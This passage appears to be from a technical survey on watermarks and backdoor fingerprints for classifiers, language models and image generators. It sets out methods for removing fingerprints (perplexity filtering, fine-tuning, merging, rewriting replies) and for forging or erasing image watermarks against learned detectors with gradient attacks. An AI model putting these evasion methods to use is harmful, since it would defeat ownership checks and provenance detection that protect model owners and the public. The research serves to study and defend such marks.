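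Next, Alice needs a much larger sample. If she draws 8 × 10¹⁴ cards, eight times as many as exist, she misses any particular card with probability e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. She then knows all but about 335 of the stolen cards. She relabels 50 of those she knows, so her model is wrong on about 385 cards in total, well within the limit.

An independent competitor with the same budget also misses each card with probability e⁻⁸. He knows all 50 triggers about 98.3 per cent of the time and almost never errs on a random list. He therefore passes about 99 per cent of Alice's tests, so uniqueness now holds.

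Bob can have far more resources than before. Suppose he has Alice's model and 10 billion labelled cards of his own. He can then easily read the model, whose list of stolen cards takes up about 47 million bits. His sample contains at least one of the 50 queried cards in only 0.5 per cent of tests. In the rest, he can't recognise the triggers, because every set of cards that f labels clean is equally likely to be the trigger set. He therefore still passes only about half the time. He also now has a reason to steal the model, because his own 10 billion cards include only about 100 of the stolen ones. All four conditions hold, so Alice has a watermark.

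The same task has a defence simpler than Rejectron. A defender draws 8 × 10¹⁴ cards, remembers every label, and raises the alarm if any of the 50 queries is a card he has never seen. Ordinary lists of queries pass 98.3 per cent of the time. If the alarm is silent, he has seen every query and answers all of them correctly. This guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every label and which cards the defender has not seen. At this error rate, the general lemma would require a batch of about 4 × 10³⁵ queries, because it covers every distribution and every class of the same VC dimension.

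These two results are compatible because the thief and the defender do the same job with different budgets. A thief with 10 billion cards can't remove the watermark from the stolen model, while one with 8 × 10¹⁴ cards doesn't need that model. A watermark can only work against a thief whose budget is smaller than the owner's, and the defender's budget is as large as the owner's.

The watermark weakens gradually between the two budgets. A thief with 10¹² cards has seen at least one of the 50 triggers in 39 per cent of the tests that use them, and a thief with 10¹³ cards in more than 99 per cent. In those tests his own data contradicts f, so he can raise the alarm, or call the whole list stolen and pass.

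The card register is an extreme case because it contains no pattern to learn. Knowing one stolen card doesn't help anyone find another, so a party with a larger budget can only memorise more cards. A model that reads road signs learns something from each photograph that helps with the next, so a thief with a modest number of photographs might correct a planted error that he has never seen. The card register proves that the definitions of a watermark and a defence are compatible, but it doesn't show how large a gap in budgets the owner of an image classifier would need.

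The table lists an owner who tests a suspect as the attacker, and a thief or competitor who answers as the defender. The card register gives budgets in labelled examples unless an entry is marked otherwise.

| Task | Attacker's budget | Defender's budget | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class of VC dimension d with an efficient empirical risk minimiser | Unlimited | Polynomial in d and 1/ε; batches of d log²(d)/ε³ queries | Defence: error of at most 7ε/6 or an alarm, with probability at least 1 − ε |
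| Card register, d = 10⁶, ε = 0.02 | 10¹⁰ | Thief: 10,000 gates | Unremovability and undetectable queries, but no watermark, because uniqueness fails |
| Card register, d = 10⁶, ε = 0.02 | 10¹⁰ | Independent model: up to 10¹⁰ | Transferable attack that succeeds about half the time |
| Card register, d = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | Thief: up to 10¹⁰ | Watermark: an independent competitor passes about 99% of tests, a thief about 50% |
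| Card register, d = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁹ | Unlimited | 8 × 10¹⁴ | Defence for batches of 50: no errors or an alarm; 98.3% of ordinary batches pass |
| Reading an encrypted bit, VC dimension 0 | Enough to encrypt | Any polynomial | Transferable attack, if the encryption is secure |

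## What carries over from classifiers to generative models

The proof that every learnable classification task has a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack relies on accurate models agreeing with each other, as two accurate road-sign classifiers do on almost every photograph. Two good language models almost never write the same story, so the proof doesn't automatically extend to models that generate text or images.

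### The step that compares two answers

The defender in that proof flags a batch of queries if his published model f disagrees with a second set of answers on too many of them. Each query has one correct label, so when the two disagree, at least one answer is wrong.

Suppose each query instead asks for the essay with twenty open word choices, which has about a million equally good versions. Two good models would choose the same version about once in a million queries, so the defender would flag almost every ordinary batch. Comparing meanings instead of words would not always help, because two good answers to a story prompt may have different characters, plots and endings.

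The rest of the proof doesn't compare answers. If the value of the game is low, Alice's strategy still gives her a watermark or a transferable attack, with "error" now meaning an unacceptable answer. If the value is high, Bob's strategy still tends to give acceptable answers or raise the alarm. The proof therefore seems to show that every generative task also has a watermark, a transferable attack or a defender who may replace his model's answers after seeing the queries. But it no longer shows that the defender can tell when his published model is wrong. Głuch and colleagues don't claim this version, which would have the same weak constants as the original.

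### Producing answers and checking them

Głuch and colleagues trace the obstacle to the relation between generation (producing a good answer) and verification (judging a given one). When there are only two labels, a program that can do one can also do the other. If it can label inputs, it can check a proposed label by comparing it with its own, and if it can check labels, it can produce one by trying both. Neither method works for long replies. A reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5000 possible values, too many to try, and a good reply can differ from the program's own, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the reply is good.

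For open-ended outputs, there is no known general way to turn the ability to check an answer into the ability to produce one, or the reverse. Anyone can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but finding them may be infeasible. In the encrypted circle task, by contrast, a model can produce a correct encrypted label but can't check one without the secret key.

Głuch and colleagues conjecture that their results could extend to generative tasks if a quality oracle Q, which scores every pair of prompt and answer, replaced the correct labelling, but they don't give an exact statement or a proof. One open choice is whether the thief should have access to Q. In classification, neither player has the correct labelling, because a thief who could look up labels wouldn't need the stolen model. But a thief with Q would still have to find a good answer, so the definition wouldn't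 become trivial.

An exact and fast Q would also solve the defender's problem, because the defender could run f on the queries, score its answers with Q and reject if too many were bad. Every learnable task with such an oracle therefore has a defence, so the three-way statement holds trivially. But Q would have to be right even on inputs the attacker chose, and in practice Q is usually a trained network that may have adversarial examples of its own.

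The theorem on removing output watermarks also assumes that quality is easy to check, but there this helps the attacker, who can reject every change that spoils the text. Easy checking also threatens backdoor watermarks if the planted answers are bad. A thief can score his stolen model's answers before returning them, and if unusually many are bad, he knows the owner is testing him.

The cryptographic examples assume that good answers are easy to produce and hard to check. An attacker without a quality oracle can't run the random walk, so the removal theorem doesn't apply. But an output watermark still isn't protected, because an attacker who can easily produce good answers can write an unmarked one herself. A strong watermark would need a task on which the model can produce good answers but the attacker can neither produce them nor guide a search for them. Neither the removal theorem nor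 the encrypted tasks provides an example. Essays fall between easy and hard to check, since the automatic judges that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested were useful but often wrong.

### Detecting an attack or answering it anyway

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of the paper by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, compares a defender who must detect hostile inputs with one who may correct the answers instead. In both cases, an honest trainer draws examples, publishes a model f with error at most ε, and may keep some information private. The attacker studies f and sends a batch of queries x.

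In defence by detection, the defender returns only an alarm bit b. For every efficient attacker, he must satisfy

Pr[err(x, f(x)) ≤ ε or b = 1] ≥ 1 − δ.

In defence by mitigation, he returns new answers y as well as b, and the condition becomes

Pr[err(x, y) ≤ ε or b = 1] ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, both kinds of defender must also leave ordinary data unflagged. The definitions measure budgets in examples rather than circuit gates, and all parties run in polynomial time.

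The distinction also matters for backdoor watermarks, where unremovability rules out mitigation by the thief and the condition of undetectable queries rules out detection.

For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a defence by detection exists if and only if a defence by mitigation does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f(x) together with its alarm bit. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answers y with f(x), and raises the alarm if the mitigator does or if y and f(x) differ on more than 4ε of the queries. On ordinary data, y and f(x) usually each have error at most 2ε, so they differ on at most 4ε. If an attacker makes f err on more than 7ε of the queries and the detector raises no alarm, then y must err on more than 3ε. The mitigator's guarantee makes this unlikely.

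The conversion weakens the guarantee. The detector allows an error of 7ε instead of ε, and its false-alarm rate can rise to 8δ, or 8 per cent when δ is 1 per cent. It also relies on the same comparison as the three-way theorem, so it works only when each query has one correct answer.

### A task that needs mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser show that the equivalence fails for generation by constructing a task whose inputs have levels of difficulty. An input of level k contains a proof that someone knows k different digital signatures on the same message. A correct answer contains a proof for at least k + √k signatures (rounded down), so it is also a valid input at a higher level. Parties can get signatures only from the examples, and the proofs don't reveal any signatures. Half of the data is encrypted.

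Suppose a trainer has collected 10,000 signatures. The attacker starts with an input of level 1, runs the published model f on it, and keeps feeding f's answers back in. After about 200 rounds she reaches an input that would need a proof for more than 10,000 signatures, and f fails on it. Half the time she sends this input encrypted, and otherwise she sends an ordinary unencrypted input. The defender would recognise the hard input at once if he could read it, because fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs has a level above 20.

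A mitigator can still answer the attacker's input, which is at most about level 10,000. The mitigator needs about 100 more signatures, which he can get from a couple of hundred fresh examples, and then computes a better answer under the encryption. In general, a trainer with K examples needs on the order of √K more to withstand attackers who have far fewer than K. Detection fails even if the detector draws a number of examples polynomial in K and the attacker uses only a constant number.

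The detector can't simply run the mitigator and compare its answer with f's, because two correct ciphertexts would differ anyway.

The attacker must not know the extra signatures. The defender could collect them during training, as long as he didn't build them into the model he publishes. The trainer could also hide a stronger model for encrypted inputs inside f, so the attacker needs to confirm that f fails on her encrypted input. She can do this with identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which gives her partial decryption access. The theorem also assumes strongly unforgeable signatures, where even a second signature on an old message is hard to forge, and zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check but reveal nothing beyond the claim.

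The task also tests the conjecture that every task whose models can be attacked has a transferable attack. The attack on levels works against every model trained on K examples, but it doesn't transfer to models trained on slightly more, K plus on the order of √K. The conjecture is therefore false if the attack must defeat these slightly stronger models, but remains open if it only has to defeat models with equal resources.

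In the revised paper, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss add a task whose levels count the steps of a long computation that parallel processing can't speed up much. Up to factors polynomial in the input length, this task has neither a transferable attack of size O(S) against defenders with about √S gates nor a detection defence of size O(S) against an attacker who calls the published model about √S times. For classification, one of the two must exist when the smaller party has slightly fewer than √S gates. The generative result therefore shows that such a theorem couldn't hold with a noticeably smaller gap between the budgets, but it doesn't refute Głuch and colleagues' conjecture.

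Gluch and Goldwasser relate mitigation to the practice of making language models resist jailbreaks by giving them more computation when they answer. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns an artificial task and gives no reason to think that harmful prompts have a similar structure.

### Backdoor watermarks in language models

Researchers who put backdoor watermarks into language models usually call them fingerprints. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a trigger prompt x paired with a target reply y. The owner sends x to a suspect model and checks whether the output begins with y. The thief has all the weights and knows there may be a fingerprint, but not what it is. He can modify the model or filter out prompts that look unnatural.

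Filtering is a detection defence that works well against strange-looking triggers. MergePrint, for example, uses an automated search to find triggers that still work after someone combines the weights of several models into one, and this search produces unnatural strings. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) used a small language model to reject prompts with high perplexity. The filter blocked every ownership check without making the model less useful. This experiment directly measured a conflict between a watermark and a detection defence.

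In tests, some fingerprints survived ordinary changes to the model and others did not. *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tuned marked models for two epochs on the Alpaca, ShareGPT and Dolly datasets, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuning erased a fingerprint called Chain&Hash and made another, IF-SFT, unreliable. Merging a marked LLaMA2-7B with a mathematics model also quickly removed both, whereas KinGuard's own mark stayed near 100 per cent. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on Alpaca or the medical dataset ChatDoctor.

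*iSeal* (2025) claims only that its mark survives fine-tuning on Alpaca about as well as Instructional Fingerprinting, the method behind IF-SFT. That isn't much reassurance given KinGuard's results. The studies don't establish a general survival rate, because they use different marks and training procedures and each team tested its own new method.

These fine-tuning tests also don't measure the effect of adversarial training, because they use ordinary instructions and answers rather than prompts chosen to make the model misbehave. A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning on Alpaca might still disappear when a developer trains the model to resist such prompts, and the conflicting results for image classifiers give no firm basis for predicting whether it would.

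One kind of fingerprint relies on a model's natural weakness to adversarial prompts. *EverTracer* (2025) distinguishes fingerprints that use planted trigger-response pairs from those of ProFLingo, which plants nothing and instead searches for adversarial prompts that make the owner's model behave abnormally. A defence that removes this weakness also removes the fingerprint.

### Planted answers that aren't mistakes

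A label planted in a classifier as a watermark has to be wrong, because a correct label wouldn't distinguish the marked model from one trained independently. A generative model can instead be marked by which of several good answers it gives. Suppose each of twenty prompts has two equally good replies, and the owner trains her model to prefer one of each pair. An independent model would match all twenty with a probability of about one in a million. A defence that only corrects errors would leave these replies unchanged.

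In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) fingerprint a model by spreading a coded signature over many natural questions with two possible answers, so the evidence doesn't depend on any single exact reply. They report that the signature survived fine-tuning, pruning, merging and quantization (storing the weights with less precision) in three open models.

*SIF* (2026) puts its signal into coherent replies from models that handle images and text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its match rate was 0.89 after 8-bit quantization and 0.49 after 4-bit quantization, higher than that of any earlier method tested. The earlier methods' signals disappeared in LlavaMix, a fully fine-tuned version of the model. *SIF* attributes this to their reliance on adversarial shortcuts that force unrelated replies.

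Natural replies are vulnerable to a thief who has another model rewrite each one before returning it. If several replies are equally good, the rewriting may change the owner's preferred choice without lowering quality, much as the random walk can remove an output watermark. Someone who steals a classifier can't do this, because changing a correct label makes it wrong.

Some schemes combine the two kinds of watermark. One trains a model to put a statistical signal into its answers to healthcare questions only, so the signal is in the output but identifies the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* describes an attacker who learns which common words the scheme favours and suppresses them. The attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time while the model kept 90 per cent of its usefulness.

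### Triggers in image generators

In an image generator, both the prompt and the pictures can reveal the trigger. *Cert-LAS* (2026) measured this for a backdoor watermark called SleeperMark. Its prompt test used GPT-2 to compare how surprising each word is in context with how surprising it is on its own, then converted the largest ratio into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A ratio of 1 gives 73 per cent. SleeperMark's triggers scored above 95 per cent, which requires a ratio of about 3.

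In the image test, variety among the pictures generated with and without the trigger differed by only 2.45 per cent, so there was little in the pictures to reveal the trigger. But a thief who inspects prompts could spot it there. As with the abstract images in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, the mark therefore fails the condition of undetectable queries, even if training can't remove it.

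### When the detector is itself a classifier

The detector for an output watermark may be a neural network that classifies inputs as marked or unmarked. Like any other classifier, such a detector can have adversarial examples. These are a weakness of the detector, not of the model that produced the content.

*MetaSeal* (2025) describes how a forger can use projected gradient descent to make a detector report a watermark in an unmarked image. The forger calculates how the detector's output depends on each pixel, changes the image slightly in the direction that makes detection more likely, and repeats this while keeping the total change within a limit. The result can look identical to the original.

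The same method can remove a mark by pushing the detector's output towards a random message. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) points out that this requires access to the detector, which attackers usually don't have. They gain that access if a provider publishes a learned detector so that anyone can check a picture. Other attacks need no detector. UnMarker, for example, changes a picture's frequency spectrum as much as possible while keeping the visible difference small.

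Image watermark detectors usually use a neural network to recover the codeword, even when the watermark is based on a pseudorandom code. Wang and colleagues were making adversarial examples for the inversion process when they searched for small pixel changes that would reverse the signs of the latent. A text detector that computes parity checks directly from the tokens, by contrast, has no learned component for such an attack to exploit.

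*Reject and Report* (2026) tested adversarial forgeries against an undetectable image watermark that uses a learned hashing network to tie the mark to the picture. The forger tries to reuse the mark from a genuine picture in a new one generated from a different prompt. The detector accepted 1.8 per cent of such forgeries when the forger made no further changes. In a stronger attack, the forger also altered pixels so that a public image encoder would produce similar outputs for the forgery and the genuine picture. The forger had to guess which encoder to use because those in the hashing network were secret. Larger pixel changes didn't help because they also damaged the watermark.

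With an added check based on purification, the detector accepted none of the altered forgeries, whatever the limit on the changes. The check wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of undistorted genuine pictures and, on average, at most 2 per cent of genuine pictures under each kind of distortion tested. These results assume that the forger doesn't know the network. Other researchers have found ways around purification, which the paper leaves to future work.

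Purification adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, along with any small adversarial perturbation. Researchers developed it as an adversarial defence, but *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* also lists it as a common way to remove image watermarks. The process does not distinguish a provider's faint signal from an attacker's. This creates a practical conflict between the two meanings of robustness, but no theorem shows that the conflict must arise for every output watermark.

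By contrast, one kind of robustness supports the other in Huang and colleagues' attribute-based text watermark, because its proof requires an adversarially robust topic classifier.
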